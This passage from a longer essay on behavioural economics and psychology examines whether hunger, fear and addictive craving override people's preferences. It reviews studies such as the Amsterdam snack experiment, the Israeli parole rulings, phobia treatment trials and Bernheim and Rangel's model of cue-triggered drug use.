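Being close to food also matters for healthy people with undamaged brains. In the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, children alone in a room could wait for the experimenter and get a better treat, or ring a bell and get a worse one. They found it harder to wait when they could see either treat, though seeing the better one should have helped if they were simply comparing a treat now with a better one later. A photograph of the better treat did help. Loewenstein's explanation is that the sight and smell of real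 food make a child hungrier, while a photograph only reminds the child what the waiting is for.

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) examined how hunger affects plans as well as actions. The researchers offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and coated nuts. Each person chose a snack to receive at a fixed time a week later. When the time came, the researchers said they had no record of the earlier choice and asked which snack the person wanted now.

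Each choice took place either just after lunch, when most people would be satisfied, or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, which made four groups of fifty. The figures for delivery are derived from the numbers of people who switched.

| When choosing a week ahead | At delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Took an unhealthy snack at delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
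| Satisfied | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 44% | 82% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 26% | 70% |

The advance choices show that people predict their own appetites badly. Two groups chose a snack they knew they would receive a week later, just after lunch, when neither group should have been hungry. Yet 44 per cent of the people who were hungry when they chose asked for something unhealthy, compared with 26 per cent of those who were not. Satisfied people made the opposite mistake when they chose for an afternoon when they would be hungry. Of these, 56 per cent picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 78 per cent of the people who were already hungry. Read and van Leeuwen call these errors *empathy gaps*, because people seem to have trouble putting themselves in the place of their future selves. People did take some account of their future hunger, since in both states they chose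 more unhealthy snacks for a time when they expected to be hungry.

Of the 99 people who chose fruit a week ahead, about 70 took an unhealthy snack at delivery, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Hunger made people more likely to give up fruit, but having a chocolate bar within reach was enough for most of them. Among the people who had planned to eat fruit, 82 per cent switched if they were hungry at delivery, and about 65 per cent switched if they were not. The last row of the table covers people who had just had lunch on both occasions, and the share taking an unhealthy snack still rose from 26 to 70 per cent. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to present bias, the extra weight that people give to whatever arrives now.

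They also compare the hungry people who planned fruit for another hungry afternoon to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The people planning fruit knew how hunger felt because they were hungry at the time. They were willing to demand restraint from themselves next week but not today.

None of this establishes that anyone acted against a preference. Nobody asked the people who took the chocolate whether they still thought fruit would be better. Some may have thought so, since many felt they ought to stick to their original choice until the researchers reminded them that they could have anything. Others may have reasonably decided that one free Mars bar would do them no harm. The researchers also inferred hunger from the time of day, and people at half past four are tired as well as hungry.

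### Hungry judges and hungry gamblers

If hunger makes people disregard everything except food, it might also impair decisions that have nothing to do with food. The most famous evidence for this comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined more than a thousand rulings by eight judges, whose days were divided into sessions by two food breaks. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 per cent of the time. By the end, the rate had fallen almost to zero, and after the break it returned to about 65 per cent. Many people have taken this to mean that a prisoner's chance of a favourable ruling depends on when the judge last ate.

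There are good reasons to doubt that hunger explains the pattern. In a reply published the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard noted that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. But Andreas Glöckner (2016) showed that the pattern could arise without hunger. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. If a judge avoids starting a case that looks long just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick refusals. Glöckner simulated a judge who planned this way and never got hungry, and found a fall in favourable rulings of similar size. The psychologist Daniel Lakens has also argued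 that the reported effect is implausibly large, because if hunger affected people that strongly, everyone would have noticed the disruption before lunch.

Even if the pattern were real, the cause might be fatigue. Danziger and colleagues did not measure hunger, and they suggested that the judges were mentally worn out. The pattern also wouldn't show that hunger or fatigue overrode the judges' preferences. A tired or hungry judge who refuses parole because refusing is easier has made a careless decision, but there is no sign that he preferred to grant parole while refusing it.

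Other evidence suggests that hunger can improve some decisions. Pacific Standard's *Why It's Wise to Gamble First, Eat Later* reports that the psychologist Denise de Ridder and her team found that hungry people made better choices in complex situations with delayed rewards. One of their tests was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks and win or lose money. Two decks pay large prizes but lead to losses in the long run, while the other two pay small prizes but lead to gains. Nobody tells the players which is which. Hungry players drew more from the profitable decks than players who had eaten. The team suggested that hungry people rely more on gut feelings, which can be useful when a problem is too complicated to calculate.

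The groups were small, so the benefit may not be dependable. The result is also less of a problem for Loewenstein than it first appears, because he predicts that hunger makes people short-sighted about food but doesn't affect their choices about money. Jordan Skrynka and Benjamin Vincent (2019) tested that prediction more directly. They asked people to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, once after a meal and once after about ten hours without food. Hunger made people much less patient about food and somewhat less patient about money and music downloads. It therefore seems to affect decisions about food most and other decisions somewhat, without shutting down deliberation.

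### When hunger overrides a preference

Loewenstein says it makes sense to eat when hungry. Someone who plans to have lunch at two but eats at one because she is very hungry has changed her mind for a good reason. She had preferred to wait because she assumed waiting would be comfortable, and it wasn't.

Suppose a man is due to have an operation in the morning, and the hospital has told him not to eat because food in his stomach could be dangerous under the anaesthetic. He wakes up hungry and eats some toast. If he forgot the instruction, he made a mistake. If he thought it over and decided he would rather postpone the operation than stay hungry, he acted on a new preference, perhaps a foolish one. But if he still thinks as he makes the toast that he would much rather have the operation, even allowing for his hunger, then hunger is making him act against his own preference. Loewenstein's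 formula describes this last case, in which the man's behaviour implies a higher value for the toast than he thinks even his hunger can justify.

In 1944 and 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys put 36 volunteers, all conscientious objectors, on a semi-starvation diet for about six months to learn how to help starving civilians. They believed in the project and knew that eating anything extra would damage it. *The Biology of Human Starvation* (Keys et al., 1950) describes one volunteer working in a grocery who lost all willpower and ate some biscuits, a bag of popcorn and two overripe bananas before he could "regain control" of himself. He was very upset and later vomited. His struggle to stop while there was still food to eat is better evidence of what he preferred at the time than any later regret, because people also regret things they fully wanted to do. It suggests that he still preferred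 to keep to the diet even as he picked up, peeled and ate each banana. If so, this was akrasia as well as override, unless hunger had left him unable to make any judgement at all.

Other people endure much more hunger without giving in. In 1981 Bobby Sands, an Irish republican prisoner in Northern Ireland, refused food for 66 days until he died, and nine other men died in the same strike. In a diary he kept for the first seventeen days, Sands wrote that the staff had put a table in his cell and were leaving his meals on it, and he admitted to wanting wholemeal bread, cheese and honey. By Loewenstein's account, food left in plain view for weeks should have been close to irresistible to someone that hungry.

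Hunger strikes test that account imperfectly. Strikers often report that the pangs fade after the first few days, so a man in his sixth week may be starving without feeling especially hungry. Strikers are also unusually determined, with comrades watching and a public promise to keep. But Sands did feel hungry, at least at first, and he did not eat. The promise and the comrades gave him further reasons to refuse, which could affect what he did only if he was still able to act on them. So severe hunger does not always override a preference, and when someone does eat, an observer can't assume that hunger left them no choice.

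Hunger strikers are also a problem for Loewenstein's measure of the conflict, which compares what people do with what they see as their own self-interest. A man who starves himself for a cause may know that eating would be better for him. If hunger drove him to eat, he would be serving his self-interest but acting against his preference. A test for override therefore has to compare what people do with what they prefer, whether or not it is good for them.

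The World Medical Association tells doctors not to force-feed a hunger striker who has made an informed and voluntary refusal. During the 1981 Irish hunger strike, some prisoners lost consciousness after weeks without food, and their relatives had to decide whether to allow treatment. Several allowed it, and those men lived. An unconscious man's need for food didn't show whether he wanted to continue the strike, so his relatives could judge his preference only from what he had said and done while he could still choose to eat.

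## Fear that stops people doing what they have decided to do

A man with a phobia of spiders wants to fetch his bicycle from the shed, but there is a spider on the wall beside it. He is certain it can't hurt him, yet he takes two steps in, stops, and goes back to the house. Fear more often stops people from doing what they had decided to do, whereas hunger draws them towards things they had decided to avoid. Loewenstein uses phobias to illustrate how a visceral factor can override deliberation. He writes that people with phobias typically know that the thing they fear is harmless, but their fear stops them acting on this judgement.

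Nothing physically held the man back, and unlike Darwin in front of the puff adder, he had time to choose. He may therefore have preferred to leave the bicycle where it was. If fear overrode his preference, there should be some sign, other than his retreat, that he still wanted to go in when he turned back.

### How close a frightened person can get

Psychologists measure avoidance with a *behavioural approach test*. In a typical version, a live spider sits in a lidded container at the far end of a room. The tester asks the person to walk up to it, take off the lid and let the spider crawl onto their hand, and says they may stop at any point. The more stages the person completes, the higher their score, and many testers also ask how afraid they feel at each stage. Peter Lang and David Lazovik used an early version in 1963 with a harmless snake in a glass case, and recorded how far away people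 stopped.

The score shows how far a person fell short of their aim only if the tester knows the aim. Someone who stops two metres from the spider may have wanted to hold it, or may have come to please a spouse and never meant to go further. Asking people how far they expect to get also helps, because this can differ from how far they want to get. If a woman wants to hold the spider, expects to reach the table and stops at the door, she has misjudged how far she would get. Only her failure to hold the spider could show that she acted against a preference.

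Where people stop also depends on what the tester says. In the 1970s, Douglas Bernstein and colleagues found that people faced what they feared for longer, or got closer to it, when the tester urged them on than when the tester invited them to stop if they felt anxious. So when someone with a phobia says "I can't", they don't usually mean it in the way a man with a broken leg means he can't run. But the finding doesn't show that people preferred to stop. Encouragement may have helped them do what they already wanted, as a friend's company can help a smoker refuse a cigarette.

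Loewenstein may also be too confident that people with phobias know they are safe. The American Psychiatric Association used to require that adults recognise their fear as excessive before a clinician could diagnose a phobia. It dropped this requirement in 2013, partly because patients often overestimate the danger. If the man at the shed retreats because he thinks the spider will leap at his face, he is acting on a false belief. His retreat can count as fear overriding his decision only if he still thinks, at the door, that nothing bad will happen.

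### What choosing treatment reveals

In exposure therapy, patients approach the thing they fear in small steps and stay at each step until the fear subsides. In 1991, Lars-Göran Öst, Paul Salkovskis and Kerstin Hellström reported a trial of 34 people with a phobia of spiders. They randomly assigned each person to either one session of up to three hours with a therapist or a manual that explained how to do the exposure alone. In the therapist group, 71 per cent improved by a clinically significant amount, compared with 6 per cent in the manual group.

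These people with phobias had volunteered for treatment that meant spending hours close to something they normally avoided. Their willingness to accept the time and discomfort is better evidence of what they wanted than a remark to friends. Even an economist who ignores what people say would count it, since going to a clinic is a choice. However, most people with phobias never seek treatment, and their avoidance may suit them well enough.

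Choosing treatment doesn't prove that the patients' earlier avoidance went against their preferences. A patient might prefer meeting spiders calmly to avoiding them, and avoiding them to meeting them in terror. Avoiding spiders while terrified of them and paying for a treatment that removes the terror would both fit these preferences. Similarly, someone who wants to swim but hates cold water might stay on the beach until they can buy a wetsuit, and we wouldn't say the cold had overridden their preference for swimming. On this view, fear makes approaching spiders unpleasant, and treatment makes it less so.

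In exposure therapy, the patient has to face the terror before getting any relief. The people with the manual had signed up for this and knew what steps to take, yet almost none of them improved. They may have been too frightened to follow the steps alone, which would suggest that fear stopped them from doing something they had judged worthwhile. But the manual may also have been a poor way to teach the therapy, or they may have neglected it like any other homework. We can't tell which from the success rates alone.

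### Volunteers who withdrew

Fear also stops people who have no phobia. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2010), in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, asked students whether they would tell a funny story to their class in five days for $2. In one group of 30, ten agreed. When the day came, the researchers asked all 30 again. Six of the ten volunteers withdrew, and none of the students who had refused changed their minds.

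Edward Welch, one of the researchers, had already found the same pattern when he offered students $1 to tell a joke the following week. Six of his nine volunteers withdrew at the last moment, while none of the 49 who had declined changed their minds.

Across the two classes, 12 of 19 volunteers withdrew and none of the 69 others replaced them. If students had been undecided, or had answered carelessly the first time, some of those who had refused should have stepped forward on the day. Something about the moment of performing put people off. This could have been fear or something more mundane, such as realising that they didn't know any funny stories.

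To test whether fear was responsible, Van Boven and colleagues showed another 31 students an 82-second clip from the horror film *The Shining* before asking them to volunteer. Only two agreed, and neither was still willing five days later. The clip had nothing to do with telling stories, so the researchers think being frightened gave students a better sense of how they would feel in front of the class.

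A follow-up experiment tested whether frightened people turn down any request. Of the students who had just seen the clip, 12 per cent said they would dance in front of other students for $5, compared with 28 per cent of those who had not yet seen it. About as many students agreed to transcribe two interviews, a tedious job with no audience, after the clip (45 per cent) as before it (50 per cent). This suggests that fear put them off performing in particular, though the difference for dancing could have been due to chance.

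People also overestimate their courage when they only imagine an offer. Van Boven and colleagues asked 52 students whether they would dance alone in front of their class to a James Brown song for $2, and 17 said yes. When they made the offer for real to 61 others, two accepted. On average, students imagining the offer wanted about $9 to dance, while those facing a real performance wanted about $33.

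Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005), in *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, found a similar gap when they offered students $5 to mime something like a stapler or a willow tree. Of those who might really have to perform, 15 per cent agreed, while 31 per cent of those who only imagined the offer said they would. The students facing a real performance guessed that 39 per cent of others in their position would agree. So even people who feel this fear underestimate it in others, which could lead an observer to mistake a frightened person's refusal for a lack of interest.

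The experiments don't establish that the students who withdrew from telling a story acted against their preferences, and nobody asked these students whether they still wanted to perform. Van Boven and colleagues describe them as mispredicting their preferences. On that reading, their mistake was to volunteer, and it was not irrational to refuse later to risk humiliation for $2. The students who were offered money to dance could also name a price, which suggests that they were weighing embarrassment against money and that fear had not left them unable to choose.

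### Trembling on a safe walkway

In 2007 a glass walkway opened at the Grand Canyon, extending 70 feet from the rim about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. A reporter watched one woman clutch the side and a security guard's arm, not daring to move towards the transparent centre. Other visitors walked out to the middle, many of them trembling, though they presumably would not have gone if they had doubted that the glass would hold.

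Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, coined *alief* for the state that makes these visitors tremble. An alief is a cluster of linked responses that something in a person's mind or surroundings sets off automatically. It usually consists of a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move. On the walkway, these are the appearance of a cliff edge, fear, and the beginnings of a retreat. Gendler puts the visitor's alief into words as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" Meanwhile, the visitor believes the walkway is safe and intends to cross it. Both states affect the visitor's muscles, so the visitor walks, but hesitantly.

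Gendler argues that more familiar explanations don't fit. The visitors don't doubt that the walkway is safe, because people who thought they had really risked their lives would feel lucky to be back on solid ground. They haven't forgotten that the glass is solid, or they would do far more than hesitate. They also aren't deceiving themselves, since they readily say that the walkway is safe.

She also draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. In one, people watched sugar go into two bottles, then labeled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat from the second bottle, even though they had chosen which bottle got which label. In a later version, people were still reluctant when the bottle was labeled as *not* containing sodium cyanide. They had no reason to believe, or even imagine, that it contained poison. The word "cyanide" seems to have been enough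 to put them off.

In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) objects that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of Gendler's cases. A visitor might believe that the glass is safe but hate the feeling of being high up, and turn back to get rid of the feeling. This explains a decision to leave well, but it explains the trembling less well, because people don't tremble in order to get something they want. It also doesn't easily explain one of Gendler's own experiences. She had left her wallet at home and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining why she needed the cash, she began searching her bag for her wallet to put it in. She knew that the wallet wasn't there, so no desire of hers could make it sensible to look.

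The visitor who trembles all the way to the centre and back has done what they preferred to do, even if an alief affected how they walked. The woman clutching the guard's arm is more like the man at the shed, and it is less clear that an alief can explain her behaviour. Albahari (2013) argues in *Alief or belief?* that an alief can't explain why someone refuses to step onto the glass at all. In her view, aliefs prepare a person to act quickly, but beliefs and desires guide what the person does.

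Albahari proposes to test what a person believes by setting aside what they say and do on reflection, and comparing how they act and feel with how they would if they really thought they were in danger. The trembling visitor stays on the walkway and poses for a photograph. Someone who believed it was dangerous would get off at once, so the visitor doesn't believe that. But someone with a phobia of heights who stays off the glass acts and feels just as they would if they expected it to break. Albahari concludes that this person has two contradictory beliefs, that the walkway is safe and that it isn't. If so, their refusal is not a clear case of override, because avoiding the walkway is sensible given their belief that it is unsafe.

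The problem with this argument is that it relies on inferring a belief from behaviour, much as Samuelson's theory relied on inferring a preference. Someone who thought the glass was about to break would shout at their children to come back, whereas a person with a phobia might wave to them from the rim and take their picture. Albahari's test excludes such considered behaviour, but this behaviour is what distinguishes someone who expects an accident from someone who is merely terrified. Some people with phobias may well have contradictory beliefs, especially those who become convinced of the danger only when they are close to it. Others seem to have one belief and a fear that doesn't respond to it.

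### Has the preference changed?

Suppose the man at the shed believes throughout that the spider is harmless. Fear might still have changed what he wanted. Perhaps he preferred to fetch the bicycle until he saw the spider, then preferred to leave, and wanted the bicycle again once he was back in his kitchen. If so, he always did what he preferred at the time, and his regret in the kitchen would show only what he preferred by then.

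To tell whether fear has changed people's preferences or overridden them, we have to look at what they do while they are afraid. A patient with a fear of needles, for example, might come for a vaccination and pull her arm away as the nurse approaches. If fear has changed her preference, she should refuse an offer to hold her arm still, and she may well get up to leave. If she puts her arm back and asks the nurse to hold it, she still wants the injection. The request has to come while she is frightened, because one made the day before might show only what she wanted then.

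A behavioural approach test could include a similar offer. When someone stops halfway across the room, the tester could ask whether they would like the spider brought closer. Someone who says yes, while just as frightened, wants to be near the spider but has trouble getting there. They can't prefer avoiding the spider to meeting it in terror, so the wetsuit account doesn't fit them. Researchers could also have asked the students who withdrew whether they would like the lecturer to call them up anyway. Answers to such offers are better evidence than the words "I want to but I can't", which people also use as a polite excuse.

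Responses to larger rewards are harder to interpret. If a student refuses to dance for $2 but agrees for $40, their fear may have been a reason not to dance that the larger sum outweighed. The money may also have helped them overcome a fear that was stopping them from doing something they already wanted to do. A student who refuses any amount may be unable to go through with it, or may just hate the idea that much.

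Fear can stop people doing even what it should make them want to do. Loewenstein notes that extreme fear can leave people panicking or immobile when they need to escape. For example, a woman smells smoke in a hotel corridor and knows where the exit is, but stands rigid. Before the fire she would have preferred to run, and if fear changed that preference, it should have made it stronger, so standing still satisfies neither her earlier preference nor her present one. This is a much clearer case of override than a student who keeps quiet in class. If she isn't standing still intentionally, it isn't akrasia, just as Darwin's jump wasn't. Some other people stand still in an emergency because they don't know where the exit is or are waiting for somebody to tell them what to do.

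### When the fear is right

People sometimes sense a danger that their deliberation has missed. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was fighting what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong, though he couldn't say what. He ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. The lieutenant attributed his escape to extrasensory perception. Klein thinks his experience let him notice that the room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire before he could explain what was wrong.

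Some laboratory evidence suggests that feelings can come before explicit knowledge. In 1997, Antoine Bechara and colleagues measured how much people sweated during the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game with two profitable decks and two losing ones. Before healthy players could explain which decks were bad, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat more when about to draw from them. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes did not sweat in anticipation and kept drawing from the losing decks. But when Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully in 2004, they found that players who chose well usually knew which decks were better. It is therefore uncertain how often the sweating comes before the knowledge.

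The lieutenant took his unease seriously and chose to leave, so nothing overrode his preference. If he had instead dismissed it, decided to stay and fight the fire, and then found himself backing out of the door in fright, his fear would have overridden his preference. But he would have preferred to stay only because he thought the fire was in the kitchen, and he cared far more about getting his crew out alive than about saving the house. If they had followed him out, the override would have given him what he most wanted.

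This makes it risky to treat every fear that conflicts with a decision as an obstacle to remove. Someone with a spider phobia can learn that the fear is mistaken by holding a harmless spider and seeing that nothing happens, but the lieutenant could only have tested his fear by staying in the house.

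## Addiction and craving

Unlike hunger and fear, craving is something people partly bring on themselves. The woman outside the bar would not have craved a cigarette on Tuesday if she had never smoked, and she might not have craved one that evening if she had stayed at home. She probably knew this on Sunday, when she told her friends she wanted to stay off cigarettes. People who expect a craving can prepare for it. Their preparations are also choices, so an observer can use them, as well as the smoking, as evidence of what they want.

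In *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel built a theory of addiction around such preparations. They describe someone who plans ahead as carefully as any consumer in an economics textbook but sometimes takes a drug when they would prefer not to.

### A model of smoking by mistake

The model represents a person's history with a drug as an *addictive state*, a whole number from 0 up to some maximum. Someone who has never used the drug is in state 0. Each use moves them up a state until they reach the maximum, and each period without the drug moves them down one, though never back to 0.

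A person starts every period in the *cold mode*, in which they weigh all their options and foresee the consequences, including their own lapses. They first choose whether to spend the period at a party where people are smoking, at home with a book, or in a clinic where they can't get the drug. The party is the most enjoyable and the clinic the least.

Chance then determines which cues they meet, such as a familiar smell or a friend holding out a packet. A strong enough cue puts them into the *hot mode* for the rest of the period, and they use the drug regardless of their preferences. Otherwise they do what they had planned. The hot mode is more likely at the party than at home. It also tends to be more likely as the addictive state rises, because the brain has learned to connect more cues with the drug.

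The person's preferences are the same in both modes. Other economists treat a craving as a temporary change of taste, which makes a cigarette worth more to someone who craves it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that this may happen too, but they leave it out to study the mistakes separately.

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, express all this in one equation. In slightly simpler notation, the value of being in state *s* is:

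*V*(*s*) = max { *u* + *σb* + *δ*[(1 − *σ*)*V*(*s*⁻) + *σV*(*s*⁺)] }

Here *u* is the person's well-being in this period without the drug, and *b* is the extra pleasure of using it. Both can depend on the state and on how the person spends the period. *σ* is the probability that they use the drug. They move to state *s*⁻ if they abstain and to state *s*⁺ if they use it. The discount factor *δ*, a number below 1, makes later well-being count for less. The person picks the plan that makes the whole expression largest.

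The unusual part of the model is *σ*, which is 1 for someone who goes to the party meaning to smoke and 0 for someone in the clinic. For someone who means to abstain, at the party or at home, *σ* is the chance of entering the hot mode there. If that chance were always zero, this would be an ordinary model of a rational consumer.

Suppose the woman moves between only two states. She is in state 1 if she did not smoke the evening before and in state 2 if she did. Each period is one evening, *δ* is 0.9, and she can't afford the clinic. The other numbers are invented.

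| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being from an evening at the bar | 10 | 4 |
| Well-being from an evening at home | 9 | 3 |
| Extra pleasure from smoking | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of the hot mode at the bar | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of the hot mode at home | 10% | 60% |

Her best plan is to stay at home every evening and try not to smoke, which gives *V*(1) = 82 and *V*(2) = 72. On an evening when she is in state 1, her options compare as follows:

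- Staying at home: 9 + 0.1 + 0.9(0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 72) = 82
- Going to the bar and trying not to smoke: 10 + 0.5 + 0.9(0.5 × 82 + 0.5 × 72) = 79.8
- Going to the bar to smoke: 10 + 1 + 0.9 × 72 = 75.8

In state 2 the same options are worth 72, 70.6 and 69.8. So she stays at home although the bar is more fun. In state 1 she would stay at home even if the evening there were worth only 7 to her, so she would give up 3 units of well-being to avoid the cues for one night.

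She makes this sacrifice only because she can't rely on herself. Without the hot mode, she would go to the bar every evening, not smoke, and reach a value of 100. A woman who wrongly believed she could always refuse would also go every evening, but would smoke on at least half of those evenings and reach a value of about 66.

A treatment that made relapse less likely for heavily addicted people could encourage beginners who think ahead to smoke more, because addiction would be less of a threat to them.

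### Failed attempts and precautions

In 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, but only 4.7 per cent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, begin their list of behaviour that makes addiction distinctive with these figures. The pattern persisted in 2022, when about 68 per cent of adult smokers wanted to quit and 53 per cent had tried within the past year, but only about 9 per cent had succeeded, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because the 2022 rate is for people who had quit for at least six months.

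These figures alone don't show that anyone smoked against their preference, because a smoker may want to have quit without wanting to go through quitting. The timing of relapse makes this explanation less convincing. Withdrawal is worst soon after a person stops and then fades, yet people often go back to a drug months or years later, after they have been through most of the discomfort of quitting.

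Relapse also depends on surroundings. Many American soldiers became addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam, and the sociologist Lee Robins found that only about 12 per cent of them became addicted again within three years of coming home. Other young men treated for addiction in the same period relapsed far more often. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the veterans had left their cues behind. The veterans had also left behind a war and a supply of cheap, very pure heroin, so they had less reason to take the drug.

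The precautions that addicts take are stronger evidence that they act against their own preferences. Some people who drink too much take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink alcohol. Others check into locked clinics, often because they expect cravings there and want to be unable to act on them. In standard consumer theory, an extra option can't make anyone worse off, because they can always ignore it. A rational drinker would therefore have no reason to take disulfiram, because they could simply refuse the drink.

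Still, a man who takes disulfiram at breakfast shows only what he prefers at breakfast. He may expect that by evening he will sincerely prefer to drink, and want to thwart that later preference while he can. Some economists explain addiction this way, through present bias. Bernheim and Rangel reply that under such theories people always do what they prefer at the time, so they could never correctly call what they are doing a mistake. But some addicts do call it that. The pharmacologist Avram Goldstein describes a man who rushed out of his house to find heroin, although "he knew while it was happening" that this would be disastrous.

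This is one man's account of himself, and someone who wanted to be excused would say the same. An appeal for help in the middle of a craving is harder to dismiss. Recovering addicts often rely on a mentor or friend to distract them when the urge comes, and Bernheim and Rangel report that reminding someone of consequences they already know makes them less likely to use the drug, at least for a while. A member of Alcoholics Anonymous who phones her mentor while staring at a bottle is like the patient who asks the nurse to hold her arm still, because she would have no reason to call if the craving had changed her preference.

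### Wanting without liking

To explain how a cue could make people smoke without making them prefer smoking, Bernheim and Rangel rely on the work of neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge. Robinson and Berridge argue that the brain produces the pleasure of a reward separately from the pull towards it. They call the pleasure *liking* and the pull *"wanting"*, in quotation marks because people can feel it towards things they have no considered desire for.

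Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that the first clue to their theory came from experiments on rats. The experiments destroyed almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of the brain then thought to produce pleasure. The rats stopped seeking food and would not eat by themselves, but when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. They seemed to like the sugar without "wanting" it. Robinson and Berridge proposed that addiction is the reverse, with "wanting" growing while liking stays the same or declines. Repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more and more strongly to drug cues, and the change can last for years after they stop using.

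In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) made rats pursue something that hurt them, using a method from *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020). Each rat was in a chamber with a metal rod that gave it an electric shock on contact. The researchers had altered neurons in the rat's central amygdala, a brain region that helps make things motivating, so that laser light would activate them. The laser came on whenever the rat was within two centimetres of the rod.

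Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, took an average of 1.75 shocks a day over three days. On the first day they spent about two minutes kicking bedding towards the rod, as rats do with things that threaten them, and then mostly kept away. Rats in which the laser activated every type of neuron in the region took 13.9 shocks a day, and those in which it activated only neurons with one type of dopamine receptor took 14.5. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, both of these groups climbed over it and shocked themselves ten to twelve times in twenty minutes, compared with about once for the controls. On a day without the laser, the two groups that responded to it took only 3 and 2.1 shocks, but both took more than 11 the next day, when it was back on.

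The pleasure of the laser can't be the main reason the rats took shocks from the rod. When Nguyen and Berridge let them switch on the laser with no rod and no shocks, some did so eagerly, but about four in ten ignored it, and those rats had taken about 14 shocks a day from the rod. It is less clear how the shocks felt. The attracted rats hardly buried the rod, so the stimulation may have made it less frightening as well as more attractive.

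Robinson and Berridge describe an effect in drug users similar to the one seen in rats given laser stimulation of the brain. The psychologist Marian Fischman let cocaine users press one button for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel and another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high but did not grow.

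None of this is yet acting against a preference, because a preference compares options and "wanting" is a pull towards one thing that need not involve any comparison. Fischman's volunteers got nothing from pressing the cocaine button, but they had no preference against pressing it. Liking also differs from preferring, though Bernheim and Rangel come close to equating the two.

"Wanting" could move the woman to smoke while she still prefers not to. In their 2002 paper, Bernheim and Rangel suggested that cues narrow a person's attention to the drug and the high, so that they don't properly consider the alternatives. By 2005 they had proposed a more specific account, in which addictive drugs act directly on a simple brain mechanism that learns from experience how much pleasure to expect from an action. The mechanism then predicts far more pleasure than the drug delivers, and reasoning can sometimes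 overrule this prediction but can't correct it.

When Dickinson set out for the watermelon stall, he wrongly believed that he would enjoy the watermelon. On this account, the woman makes the same kind of mistake if her craving convinces her that the next cigarette will be wonderful. But someone who has smoked for thirty years may know exactly how little she will enjoy it, and if the impulse moves her anyway, it is an override.

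### The case that addicts do what they prefer

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that addicts can be as rational as anyone else. In their model, a person's well-being *u* depends on how much of the drug they take now, *c*, and on a stock of past use, *k*. A harmful addiction has two features:

∂*u*/∂*k* < 0 and ∂²*u*/∂*c*∂*k* > 0

Tolerance means that past smoking makes a person worse off, and reinforcement means that it also makes the next cigarette worth more to them. A rational person foresees both effects and may still start smoking, perhaps because they are having a miserable year and care more about getting through it than about their health at sixty. A long-time smoker may well be unhappy, but would be unhappier without cigarettes.

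Becker and Murphy also account for the 70 per cent of smokers who say they want to quit, comparing them to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both groups mean that they will do it once they find a way that makes the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term disadvantages. Someone who tries to quit, finds it worse than expected and starts again has learned more about how hard quitting is. A defender of the theory can add that smokers lose nothing by saying they want to quit, and that they know what their doctors and families would like to hear.

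The theory makes a surprising prediction, which is that smokers should cut down as soon as they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, because a smaller habit will then be cheaper to keep. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found in 2001 that smokers did just that when American states announced tax rises in advance. People also smoke less when the price rises now. In an earlier study, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman estimated that a permanent price rise of 10 per cent reduces smoking by 4 per cent at first and by 7.5 per cent in the long run. (Some of the statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than it looks. In 2004 Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed that a common method of testing it would also make milk look addictive.)

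In a 2006 paper, the economist Bryan Caplan distinguishes constraints, which limit what a person can do, from preferences, which determine what they do within those limits. To tell which explains a behaviour, he asks whether the person would act differently with a gun to their head. A man with paralysed legs still would not walk, so his paralysis is a constraint. An alcoholic would put down the glass, and Caplan concludes that he could have done so all along but preferred not to.

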